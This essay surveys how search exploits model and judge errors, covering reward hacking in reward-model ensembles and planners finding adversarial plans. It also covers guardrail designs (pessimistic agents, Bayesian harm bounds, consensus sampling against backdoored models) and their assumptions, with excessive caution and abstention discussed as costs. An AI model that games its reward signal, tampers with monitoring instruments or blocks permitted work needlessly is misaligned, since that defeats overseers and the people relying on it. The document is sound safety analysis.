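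Averaging an ensemble's members reduces the curse only to the extent that their errors are independent. Arbuzov's formula says that the highest-scoring of *N* equally good items is overestimated by the standard deviation of the score's error times the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard bell curve. The aerosol planner's rollouts had a shared error of about 0.6 degrees, which varied from plan to plan, and separate errors of about 0.1 degrees. If the planner compares 1,000 equally effective plans, averages fifty rollouts of each, and picks the plan with the highest predicted cooling, it will overestimate the cooling by about 3.2 × 0.6, or 1.9 degrees. The fifty rollouts of the chosen plan will still differ by only about 0.1 degrees.

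Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards what the analyst expected beforehand:

corrected estimate = prior expectation + λ × (estimate − prior expectation)

Here λ is the share of the variation in the estimates that reflects real differences. If the plans' true effects also vary by 0.6 degrees, λ is 0.5, and the planner should halve the estimated advantage of its top-ranked plan. But a planner that mistook the spread of 0.1 for the whole error would calculate λ as 0.97 and reduce the advantage by only 3%.

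### Searches that find the model's mistakes

Many planners use the scores of early candidates to decide which to try next, instead of choosing from a fixed list. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested how this affects plans made with several published world models, including DINO-WM. One task was to steer an agent through a door in a wall to a position shown in a goal image.

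The planner used the cross-entropy method, a common search procedure. It drew 300 random sequences of actions, kept the 30 with the best predicted results, drew 300 new sequences similar to those, and repeated this for 30 rounds. The researchers ran the planner's current plan in the simulator after every round.

The planner solved 56% of the 148 problems after 11 rounds, but only 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even as the predicted results kept improving. By round 30, it no longer solved 52% of the problems it had solved at some earlier round. On all 61 problems where the researchers could compare a working plan with the later one that failed, the model rated the failed plan as better.

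A weaker link between predicted and true cost helps explain the decline. At round 10, 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. By round 20, only 44% did. The search had already found most of the real improvements, so the remaining differences in predicted cost came mainly from the model's error.

Tian and colleagues traced the error to the training data, in which the recorded positions showed the agent moving half as far as it moved in the images. The model had learned to underestimate movement, so the search chose actions that were too large. The model's error on its validation data had looked normal. After they corrected the positions and retrained the model, the final plans solved 82% of the problems. Penalising disagreement among five predictors had raised success only to 61%, probably because all five had been trained on the same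 faulty records.

Longer searches sometimes did less damage than this. In seven of thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14 to 68% of the problems the planner had already solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

### What the judges' scores cannot show

Developers of language models run a similar search when they generate many answers to a prompt, score them with a panel of judge models, and keep the best. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out which of the judges' errors such a search can exploit. In a simple case, each judge's error has a shared part *c* and a separate part *u*, like the errors of an ensemble's members. With *J* judges, the average score then has an error with variance

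Var(c) + Var(u)/J

while the expected disagreement, measured as the average squared distance between the judges' scores and their mean, is

(J − 1)/J × Var(u)

Averaging over many judges removes most of their separate errors and leaves mainly the errors they share. Disagreement reflects only the separate errors, so a panel can disagree widely and still have an accurate average.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone cannot reveal the shared part. If the true quality of some answers were two points lower and that of others two points higher, and every judge's error changed to compensate, all the scores would stay the same, and so would any statistic computed from them. To tell the two situations apart, the developer needs either an assumption about the structure of the errors or an anchor, which is a measure of quality from outside the panel.

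A single anchor with errors of its own is not enough, because its errors look like a mistake shared by all the judges. Two anchors can solve this if their errors average zero and are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors. Afrin and Shihab suggest combining different kinds of measure, such as an exact answer key and a separate judge. When they compared two anchor models from different families, the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one was a poor guide to the quality of open-ended answers.

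For a search limited to *K* candidates, the paper gives a guarantee. Apart from any constant offset in the scores, the expected overestimate of the chosen answer is at most

√(2v ln K)

and the chosen answer is on average no more than twice this amount worse than the best candidate. The number *v* limits how widely the error of the average score can vary. The guarantee requires that large errors be about as rare as they would be under a bell curve with variance *v*. The limit is then 3.0√v for 100 candidates and 4.8√v for 100,000, so a search a thousand times larger raises it by less than 60%.

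This is reassuring only if the condition holds, and a rare shared flaw can make the guarantee useless. Suppose the flaw in the opening example adds *B* points to 0.1% of the plans and the other scores are exact. The standard deviation of the error is only 0.032B. Using that as √v would give a limit of 0.15B for 100,000 plans, but half of the plans that look excellent are overrated by the full *B*. The smallest *v* that satisfies the condition gives a limit of 1.3B, which is more than the flaw adds to any plan's score.

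The guarantee also covers searches that use earlier scores to choose new candidates, but only if each new candidate's error still meets the condition given all the results so far. The cross-entropy method probably violates this, because it samples new candidates near earlier ones that may have scored well by mistake.

Afrin and Shihab also derived a guarantee for scores with a fixed range, which uses two anchors and a separate test sample in place of the bell-curve condition. They tried it on mathematics problems with 80 test prompts. The limit was valid in all 855 settings but too wide to be useful, and they estimate that a precise limit would need about 100,000 pairs of answers.

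Ensembles still helped in their experiments. When five judges chose among 32 answers to a mathematics problem, they picked a correct one 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did, and they overrated their choice less. More complex ways of combining the scores picked correct answers no more often than a plain average did.

### Reward-model ensembles in 2023

Two studies from 2023 had already shown that ensembles help under this kind of pressure, but only up to a point. They examined reward models, networks that learn from comparisons between answers to predict which answers people prefer. Developers then train a language model to produce answers that score well, or generate many answers and keep the highest-scoring one. With enough optimisation, the predicted reward can keep rising while the answers get worse.

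Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a larger reward model in place of human judges, both to label the training data for five smaller models and to score the results. The five models differed only in their random seeds. When the researchers picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final score by about 30% over a single reward model. The gain was about 75% when they deliberately reversed a quarter of the training labels. With those reversed labels, quality eventually fell when they picked answers by the average of the five scores, but not when they used the lowest score or subtracted a penalty for disagreement.

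Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human preferences on two of their three tasks and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They compared ensembles of reward models that had separate pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, with ensembles whose members differed only in the later training on preferences. On a summarisation task, a larger reward model scored the chosen answer above one from the original language model 90% of the time with separate pretraining, 87.3% with shared pretraining, and 85.3% with a single reward model.

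Even the more diverse ensembles shared some biases, and training exploited them. About half of the answers on a helpfulness task became lists, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the goal was quality, but became shorter and contained fewer numbers when the goal was factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation pushes answers far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

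Later work reduced the computation that ensembles need and explained this failure. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one network three scoring outputs instead of training three full models, and this also reduced the decline in quality. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proved that if an ensemble's members share a bias, adding members leads to the language model that their biased average favors.

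### Limiting the search

A planner can reduce the effect of selection by considering fewer plans. Suppose plans with the shared flaw always outscore excellent ones, and the planner draws a random sample of the candidates and keeps the highest-scoring plan that every member of the ensemble approves.

| Plans sampled | Chosen plan is excellent | Chosen plan is flawed | No approved plan |
|---|---|---|---|
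| 100 | 9% | 10% | 82% |
| 700 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 10,000 | almost 0% | almost 100% | almost 0% |

Sampling fewer plans lowers the risk of choosing a flawed one, but mostly because the search finds nothing. The planner's chance of finding an excellent plan never exceeds about 25%. Stopping early works better when the search reaches good plans before flawed ones, as it did in DINO-WM. Stopping at the best round kept success there at 56%, well below the 82% achieved by correcting the training data. The researchers also had to run plans in the simulator to learn when to stop.

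*Actionable Organizational States and Decision Complexity* (2026) bounds how much worse the chosen plan can be than the best one. If the model's estimate is off by at most ε for every available plan, and the search finds a plan whose estimate is within δ of the highest, the chosen plan is at most 2ε + δ worse than the best. More searching reduces δ but not ε. Because ε is the largest error on any available plan, including plans nobody has tried, a low average error in testing does not show that ε is small.

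### Staying close to familiar plans

Developers can also penalise plans that depart from the models' training data. For language models, they often use a penalty that grows as the trained model's answers become less probable under the original model. Coste and colleagues found that a single reward model needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to stop quality from declining, which considerably reduced the gains from training. An ensemble that used the lowest score or penalised disagreement needed a weight of only 0.01, with no notable loss.

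The penalty can miss errors in the way familiar parts are combined. Tian and colleagues limited every action to the range in the training data. This raised success on the wall task from 39% to 52%, but when a robot arm had to move a cube, success fell from 64% to 61%. Only 3% of the cube planner's actions had been outside the range before the limit. The failures came from sequences of ordinary actions that the model mispredicted.

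The paper's remedy is to check whether a plan's actions fit its predicted result. A small network learns to infer actions from the states before and after them, and the planner penalises plans whose actions differ from those the network infers. This raised success to 76% on the wall task and 79% on the cube task. It brought no significant gain where the planner had been failing on few problems.

A penalty on unfamiliar plans also rejects good plans that are new. For the aerosol planner, every sustained release is far from the observed record, so a strong penalty would reject all of them. A penalty based on simulated releases would allow releases similar to the simulated ones, but it would depend on the accuracy of the climate models that produced the simulations.

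### Testing on models the search never used

The planner can also keep a model out of the search and use it to test the chosen plan. In the opening example, if every excellent plan passes this test and only 5% of the flawed ones do, a plan that passes is excellent about 95% of the time. If the held-out model shares the other models' flaw and all the flawed plans pass too, the chance that a passing plan is excellent stays at 50%.

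Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with the same pretraining as the one that picked an answer rated it too highly, while models with separate pretraining scored it significantly lower. A judge not trained on the preference data also detected more loss of quality than a larger reward model that was trained on it. The geoengineering researchers ran this kind of test by replaying their strategy in NeuralGCM and LUCIE, although NeuralGCM has the same core as the model they had searched.

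A second model trained on separate data can still make the same error as the first. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) proves this with a simple example. Suppose the benefit of a treatment rises steadily up to 90% of the maximum dose, then drops to zero at the maximum. A straight line fits most of the data well, so an analyst who uses one recommends the full dose and expects 95% of the best possible benefit, but the real benefit is zero. A second line fitted to new data makes the same prediction, however much data the analyst collects.

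The researchers also simulated a programme that assigns refugees to 43 places to help them find work. They built the simulation so that no assignment could improve overall employment, yet the models estimated gains of around 60%. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that used data to optimise a decision and reported an improvement, 53 used models to estimate it.

Bastani and colleagues recommend using real outcomes from random assignments where possible. The analyst looks only at refugees who were randomly assigned to the place the new policy would have chosen, and gives more weight to those whose assignment was less likely. This avoids the models' errors, but with 43 places, few refugees match, so the estimate is very noisy. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, the team behind one of the original refugee studies used model-free estimates to establish its gains.

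One drawback of keeping a model out of the search is that the planner must choose a plan without that model's information. Repeated testing also weakens the check. Suppose all the available plans are flawed, and the held-out model wrongly approves 5% of flawed plans, independently from plan to plan. A planner that tests one plan has a 5% chance of being misled, but one that keeps replacing rejected plans, testing up to twenty, has a 64% chance. Anyone who hears that the final plan passed, but not how many were rejected before it, will therefore be too confident in it.

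## Unanimity as a condition for acting: pessimism, harm bounds and abstention

When a planner has searched for a plan that every model likes, their approval means less, but the planner can still refuse to act without it. Two rules produce that behaviour:

- Act if every member approves.
- Stop if any credible member objects.

If every member is credible and must either approve or object, the two rules permit exactly the same acts, but they differ in what the planner can conclude when nobody objects. Under the first rule, which treats unanimity as a licence, the members' approval is the planner's reason to believe the act is safe. Under the second, which treats dissent as a veto, the absence of objections means only that this check gave no reason to stop, and the planner still needs another reason to believe the act is safe.

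The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio makes a similar point about AI safety tests in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*. If a test detects bad behaviour, something must change, but an AI that passes may still be dangerous, partly because the conditions in use can differ from those in the test.

Adding a member to the ensemble also has different effects under the two rules. Under a veto, a new member can only rule out more acts, so a poor one may block good plans but can't make a dangerous plan permissible. Under a licence, each extra approval makes the planner more confident, even when the remaining risk comes from a flaw all the members share.

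Three formal designs make action depend on such agreement. Each gives a guarantee about the actions it allows, but that guarantee depends on an assumption about what the set of models contains.

### An agent that plans for the worst case

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that chooses its actions as follows:

1. It starts with a set of world models and a prior probability for each, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every observation.
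2. It ranks the models by their current probability and takes them from the top until their total exceeds a fixed fraction β.
3. For each possible policy, or rule for choosing actions, it finds the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts. It prefers the policy for which this lowest value is highest.
4. It then decides whether to let a mentor, such as a human, choose the action instead. It does so if the mentor seems likely to earn enough extra reward, or if its own best worst-case value is zero.

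The setting β controls how pessimistic the agent is. Suppose four models have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 8% and 2%, and only the last predicts that an aerosol release would ruin harvests. With β at 0.85 the agent considers only the first two models, and with β at 0.95 only the first three, so it ignores the last model's prediction in both cases. With β at 0.99 it considers all four, and that prediction determines the release's worst-case value. Cohen and Hutter suggest, informally, that a 99% pessimistic agent will act on a pattern in its observations roughly when it is at least 99% sure that the pattern is real.

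They prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, while the probability of asking the mentor falls towards zero. Their main safety result concerns any event *E* that has never happened, provided that a computer can recognise *E* within certain limits on time and memory. The probability that the agent never causes *E* for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c × w)

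where *w* is the prior probability of the true world model. The number *c* compares the truth with an imaginary twin, a model that matches the truth until *E* happens and then gives zero reward forever. It is the twin's prior probability divided by *w*.

The theorem works because the twin and the truth predict the same observations until *E* happens, so no evidence before then can make the twin less probable relative to the truth. If β is high enough, the twin stays among the models the agent considers. Any plan that would cause *E* then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either chooses another plan or turns to the mentor.

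The required pessimism can be extreme. If *w* and *c* are both 1 in 1,000, a 99% guarantee requires 1 − β to be 1 in 100 million. Cohen and Hutter point out that *w* matters less than it seems, because the mentor could first act alone for a while, and the agent could use what it learned from this as its new prior. If that raised the probability of the truth to 50%, 1 − β could be 1 in 200,000.

The twin counts against *E* even without any evidence that *E* is harmful. This is useful because nobody has to define in advance which events are bad, but the agent will also avoid harmless or beneficial events that have never happened before. A sufficiently pessimistic aerosol planner would not start the first sustained release on its own. The mentor still could, so safety would depend on the mentor's judgement.

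The agent does more than copy its mentor, however. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, and heads gives twice the reward. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

The theorem assumes that the true world model is in the set. Cohen and Hutter can make this assumption mild by including every world model that a computer could in principle simulate, but no real machine could search such a set. They acknowledge that the agent is practical only when the set of models is very simple, and a simple set is much less likely to contain the true model.

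*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses a mentor without planning for the worst case. The agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm and asks the mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. Under the paper's assumptions, it asks in a shrinking share of steps while its average reward approaches that of the best available policy. The main assumption is that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. A floor that looks normal but has become slippery could violate this assumption, and the agent might never ask for help because nothing looks unfamiliar.

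### The most cautious plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail that rejects an action if its probability of causing harm may be too high. They imagine a committee whose members have different theories of the world, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. A majority vote could go wrong if the correct member is in the minority. The highest probability of harm that any member predicts is at least as high as the correct member's prediction, so it is a safe upper limit on the true probability.

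The researchers refine this by taking into account how probable each theory is, given the data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a committee of three considers one action:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Predicted chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| B | 9% | 5% | 0.0045 |
| C | 1% | 60% | 0.0060 |

Adding up the products gives an average chance of harm of 1.1%. A guardrail that used this average and rejected anything above 2% would allow the action, even though harm is more likely than not under theory C.

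The first version of the bound applies when observations are independent and come from the same distribution. The guardrail picks the theory with the largest product, here theory C, and uses its prediction of 60%. Bengio and colleagues prove that after some finite number of observations, the true chance of harm is no higher than the chosen theory's prediction, but they don't establish how many observations are enough. The bound holds because, with enough independent data, the true theory gets nearly all the probability, so a theory that predicts less harm than the true one can no longer have a larger product.

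Observations are often not independent. Today's climate affects tomorrow's, and a planner's own actions change what it sees. The true theory's probability may then never approach 100%. But for any small number δ, that probability has at least a 1 − δ chance of never falling below δ times its starting value.

The second version of the bound uses this fact. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the truth, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

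true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm predicted by any theory kept

and this holds at every step, for every action considered. In the example, an α of 0.05 keeps theories A and B and gives a limit of 5%. An α of 0.005 also keeps theory C and raises the limit to 60%.

Choosing α therefore requires guessing the prior probability of the true theory. If that probability is 1 in 1,000 and the planner wants a 95% guarantee, α must be below 0.00005. Many improbable theories may then stay in the set, and any one of them can block the action.

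Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simple game with ten possible actions. A hidden string of ten binary digits determined the average reward for each action, and a reward above a certain limit caused an explosion that ended the game. The agent considered all 1,024 possible strings, so the true one was always among them. With a low α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which prevented most explosions but left the agent with little reward. With a high α, it rarely intervened, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average prediction.

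The guardrail limits the risk of each action, but not the total risk of a series of actions. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 actions is about 93%.

The method is most useful when two theories fit all the data equally well but make different predictions about an act nobody has tried. Bengio and colleagues give the example of one theory that predicts when harm occurs and another that predicts when an instrument records harm. As long as the instrument works, no observation can distinguish them. With a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both. If tampering with the instrument counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can reject the first attempt to tamper.

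### Answers that several models could have given

The third design is for models that generate answers, and it does not need to calculate how harmful an answer would be. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume that at least *s* of *k* models are safe, without knowing which ones. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick one of the *k* models at random and have it generate a candidate answer.
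2. Calculate how likely each of the *k* models was to generate that answer.
3. Divide the average of the *s* lowest probabilities by the average of all *k*.
4. Accept the candidate with a probability equal to this ratio. If it fails, start again, and abstain after *R* failed rounds.

Suppose there are three models and at least two are safe. If all three are equally likely to generate a candidate, the ratio is 1 and the algorithm always accepts it. If one model has a 30% chance of generating it and the other two have only a 0.1% chance each, the ratio is about 0.01, so the algorithm almost always rejects it.

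In any round, the chance of returning a particular answer equals the average of its *s* lowest probabilities. This can't exceed the average probability that the safe models give it. Over *R* rounds, therefore,

risk of an unsafe answer ≤ R × average risk of the *s* safest models

If the two safe models each produce an unsafe answer one time in a million, five rounds give a risk of at most five in a million, even if the third model's answers are always unsafe. Picking one of the three models at random would give a risk of about one in three.

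The algorithm works only if the safe models often give similar answers. Kalai and colleagues measure this overlap by taking, for each possible answer, the lowest probability any safe model gives it, and adding these up. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, the probability of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9<sup>R</sup>. Guaranteeing an answer at least 99% of the time would take 44 rounds, which would raise the limit on risk to 44 times that of the safe models.

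Overlap is the same as agreement for yes-or-no decisions, but it can be tiny for long texts because two good models rarely produce the same wording. A planner that generated detailed aerosol plans this way might abstain nearly every time, even if all its models were safe.

Kalai and colleagues tried the algorithm on images, with two ordinary sources and one that hid a made-up credit card number, invisible to the eye, in every picture. Over 30 prompts, the algorithm never returned an image with a hidden number. It abstained 37% of the time with one round and never with four. With so few prompts, the true rate of unsafe images could still be as high as 12%. The researchers describe the test as a check that the method behaves as predicted.

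They acknowledge that the method offers no protection if all the models are unsafe, and that risk can accumulate when people use it repeatedly. They expect it to work better against backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model, than against jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in several models, but some jailbreaks already work on many models.

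### When every theory omits the same process

The first two guarantees require the set to contain the true world model, an assumption called realizability. The third, for consensus sampling, requires the set to contain enough safe models.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the aerosol planner considers 100 theories. They differ in how particles grow and how clouds respond, but all assume that the soil never dries out. Under each theory, the chance that a release will cause widespread crop failure is between 0.1% and 1%. In reality the soil does dry out, and the chance is 40%.

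The guardrail takes the highest prediction, 1%, as its limit. Reducing α can't raise that limit, because it is 1% even when all 100 theories are kept. If the planner rejects only actions with a limit above 2%, it will allow the release. Planning for the worst case among these 100 theories would lead to the same mistake if even the worst of them predicted a better outcome from the release than from doing nothing.

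Consensus sampling would fail too. If every model were likely to propose this release, the average risk of the safest models would be high, and *R* times that average would be too high to be a useful limit on the risk. The models' shared error would also increase their overlap, so the algorithm would abstain less often.

The twins in Cohen and Hutter's design may still offer some protection. Suppose the planner gives each of the 100 theories a twin that is one-thousandth as probable and predicts zero reward after any sustained release. Until a release happens, the data can't distinguish a theory from its twin, so the twins together hold about 0.1% of the total probability. If β is 0.9995, the models the agent ignores hold less than 0.05%, so at least one twin must be among those it considers. The agent would then leave the decision to its mentor, even though none of its theories describes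 the soil correctly.

This protection works even if the truth is not in the set, but only if someone has already included an objection to this kind of event. The objection would be the same if the release were harmless, so the mentor learns nothing about the soil from it.

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) makes a related point about systems that learn while staying within safety limits. Its guarantee may fail if the real world's behavior falls outside the model's range of predictions, but the system still stays safe if the model's worst prediction is at least as bad as what would really happen. In the aerosol example, a theory that is wrong about the soil could still protect the planner if it predicted at least a 40% chance of crop failure for some other reason. The planner can't know whether its set contains such a theory.

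Bengio and colleagues write that if the true theory is not among those considered and the data are independent, probability concentrates on the theories whose predictions of the observations are closest to the true theory's. Their first bound would then limit the harm predicted by the closest theory, and the real harm may be very different.

A theory that correctly predicts a danger can also be excluded from the set because it is wrong about something else. Suppose one theory describes dry soil well but clouds poorly, a rival does the reverse, and each year's weather is 10% more probable under the rival. If they start out equally probable, the first theory will be about 14,000 times less probable than the rival after a century. An α of 0.0001 would then exclude it, along with its warning about the soil. The bound for dependent data protects the true theory from such exclusion, but not a theory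 that is right only about the danger.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on the harm bound, argues that nobody can independently check realizability, the assumption that the set contains an adequate theory. Checking it would require showing that the system models the world accurately enough to predict harm, which is the problem the guardrail was supposed to solve. The note accepts the proofs and credits Bengio and colleagues with stating the assumption openly. Its objection is strongest for an agent that works in many different settings. In a closed system with a few well-understood parts, engineers may have good independent reasons to think they have listed every relevant process.

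One reply is to consider a wider range of theories. Bengio says the results assume "a sufficiently broad prior", and Cohen and Hutter take the same approach with their enormous set of theories. Bengio and colleagues also hope to find bounds that need only partial theories, much as a person might give a cautious account of what could go wrong without explaining everything else. No single theory would then have to be right about the whole world, but they list finding such bounds as an open problem.

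A guarantee may look the same whether it holds or has failed. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) used simulations to test a lower limit on the probability that every part of a system succeeds. The limit held in 94 to 96% of runs, close to the intended 95%, when the model behind it was of the right kind. With the wrong kind of model, the limit was unreliable, even though the evidence the model used looked the same. Checking the success rate of each part, or how pairs of parts succeed together, would not have revealed the problem.

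In a more recent paper on Bengio's approach, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues study an AI that learns to estimate the probabilities that follow from its prior and its data. They argue that training is unlikely to produce a version that hides danger in order to pursue goals of its own. But they define safety relative to those probabilities, not to reality, and they exclude harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data. Their theorems do not establish whether the data contain enough information to recognise the hazards that matter.

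An honest predictor trained on ClimateSuite could therefore report a low risk of crop failure by mistake, without any deception. The guarantee does not cover this kind of error.

### What vetoes cost

A planner that stops whenever any member objects will also stop many safe plans. If each of fifty members wrongly objects to 2% of safe plans, independently of the others, together they will block 64% of safe plans. If the members always make the same mistakes, they will block only 2%, but all fifty will detect no more dangers than one would.

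Pessimism's drawbacks are greatest when the planner gives weight to every conceivable danger. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Chris Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Their design limits the problem by ignoring the least probable models and letting the mentor act when every option looks terrible. A planner with no mentor and a very high β might reject every action.

Bengio and colleagues likewise regard excessive caution as an unsolved problem. Even with a great deal of data, some simple theory that fits all of it may predict harm from a harmless action. They suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating actions that turn out to be safe. This would work for everyday actions, but the only way to demonstrate that a sustained aerosol release is safe is to carry one out.

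A prediction of harm may also come from a bad model. The geoengineering researchers suspected that LUCIE, the outlier among their three models, was wrong. A planner that acted only when no model predicted harm would have to heed LUCIE's prediction, while one that dismissed every outlier would sometimes dismiss the only correct model. Ranking models by how well they fit the data is a principled way to decide which ones are credible, but only if the data test the part of the model that produced the prediction of harm. If a model has predicted tropical rain poorly, that is a reason to distrust its predictions of harm from changes in tropical rain, but a much weaker reason to distrust its predictions of harm from dry soil.

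Consensus sampling can avoid giving one model a complete veto. Suppose two of three models are equally likely to generate a certain plan and the third would never generate it. With *s* set to 1, the algorithm always rejects the plan, so one faulty or hostile model could make it abstain every time. With *s* set to 2, the algorithm accepts the plan 75% of the time when it comes up. One bad model can then no longer block everything, but the algorithm will also usually accept a plan that the third model was right to exclude. The planner has to choose *s* before it can tell whether a dissenting model is bad or right.

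*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) modifies the algorithm to abstain less often. If every round fails, the algorithm abstains with probability one half and otherwise returns one of the rejected candidates with the highest ratios. This makes the system more useful for ordinary questions. But it seems the wrong choice for a plan that could cause a disaster, because abstaining is meant to help when the algorithm repeatedly fails to find agreement.

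Abstaining can itself cause harm. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) points out that even a guardrail that blocks every unsafe output could create risk by also blocking things such as warnings or medical advice. The paper also proves that no guard, however well engineered, can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one unless an algorithm can decide which outputs break the rules.

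The guardrail that Bengio, Richardson and colleagues describe compares the predicted probability of harm if the system answers with the probability if it abstains, and withholds the answer only if the increase is too large. If answering carries a 3% chance of harm and abstaining carries 2%, a fixed limit of 1% would block the answer, even though abstaining also exceeds that limit. A guardrail based on the increase might allow the answer.

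If the aerosol planner abstained, it would leave the warming as it is. The planner would also have to predict the harm from that, using the same theories that may be wrong about dry soil.

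## Stakes: deciding before an act that cannot be undone

Whether a planner should act or abstain depends on how much it could gain or lose, as well as on how likely the plan is to go wrong. Suppose acting brings a benefit *B* if the plan goes well and a loss *L* if it does harm, while abstaining brings neither. If *p* is the probability of harm, acting is better on average when

(1 − p) × B > p × L

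which means that

p < B / (B + L)

The right-hand side is the break-even risk. It is 50% if the loss would equal the benefit, 10% if the loss would be nine times the benefit, and about 0.1% if it would be a thousand times the benefit.

In the earlier example of an ensemble whose members might share a flaw, the risk after unanimous approval never fell below about 0.55%. If the loss would be a thousand times the benefit, acting is justified only when the risk is below about 0.1%, so the planner should not act, however many members approve. Reducing the chance of the flaw from 5% to 1% would still leave the risk slightly too high, at 0.11%. Unanimous approval from a second large ensemble would lower the risk enough, to about 0.03%, if its flaws were independent of the first one's.

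### When the chance of a flaw decides

In that example, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possible flaw. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show that the same can happen whenever an analysis puts the risk of a catastrophe very low. The analysis gives the probability of harm only on the condition that its own reasoning is sound. The full probability is

P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | flawed) × P(flawed)

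where the vertical bar means "given that the analysis is".

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the report is flawed, so refining the calculation inside it would make no practical difference.

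The planner's 0.55% has the same form. After a unanimous result, the first term is almost zero. The second is the chance that the members share the flaw, about 5.5%, multiplied by the 10% of plans that are harmful, because a flawed ensemble would approve those along with the rest.

Some published risk figures are so low that the second term, the risk from flawed reasoning, is bound to dominate. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10<sup>−40</sup> that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that the reasoning behind this figure is flawed, and a one in a billion chance of disaster if it is. The total risk is about 10<sup>−15</sup>, which is still tiny but 10<sup>25</sup> times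 the quoted limit.

### How often analyses are flawed

The second term requires two numbers that nobody can measure directly. For the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues looked at how often people make mistakes in other careful work:

- Biomedical journals retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.
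- Hospital staff got about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong.
- About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors.
- Audits of spreadsheets in everyday use found error rates of around 88%.

The highest of these rates is more than 10,000 times the lowest, so the choice of comparison is the argument's weakest point. Most errors are also too minor to make a dangerous plan look safe. A planner can count every error as a flaw, in which case flaws are common but seldom matter, or it can count only the rarer errors that could hide a disaster. But it must use the same definition when it estimates how common flaws are and how dangerous they are. If it combines the frequency of minor errors with the danger of major ones, it will greatly exaggerate the risk.

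Physicists worried that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. A 1999 analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year, using an argument of about thirty steps. Ord and colleagues point out that a one in 10,000 chance of error in each step would give a 0.3% chance that the argument was flawed, far more than the risk it estimated.

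The safety argument had a gap that experts had missed. It relied on the Earth and other bodies having survived similar natural collisions. In 2005, when the collider had already been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noted that observers always find themselves on a planet that has survived, even if most planets do not. Their corrected analysis still supported the original conclusion and put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

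The chance of harm if the analysis is flawed is even harder to estimate. For a familiar kind of plan, a planner could start with how often such plans do harm when nobody has analysed them, but the first act of its kind has no such record. Ord and colleagues therefore work backwards from an acceptable risk. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the chance of a flaw multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw is only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must then be below 0.15%. Someone who approves the experiment must be prepared to defend the claim that the risk is below this limit, although the calculation doesn't show what the actual risk is.

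If an analysis puts the risk at one in a billion, almost any other value would be higher, so a flaw in the analysis would probably mean that the estimate is too low. When the estimate is moderate, a flaw could just as well mean that the true risk is lower.

Another objection is that the argument may be flawed. Ord and colleagues accept this. They calculate that if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion is right, the risk is still about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's estimate.

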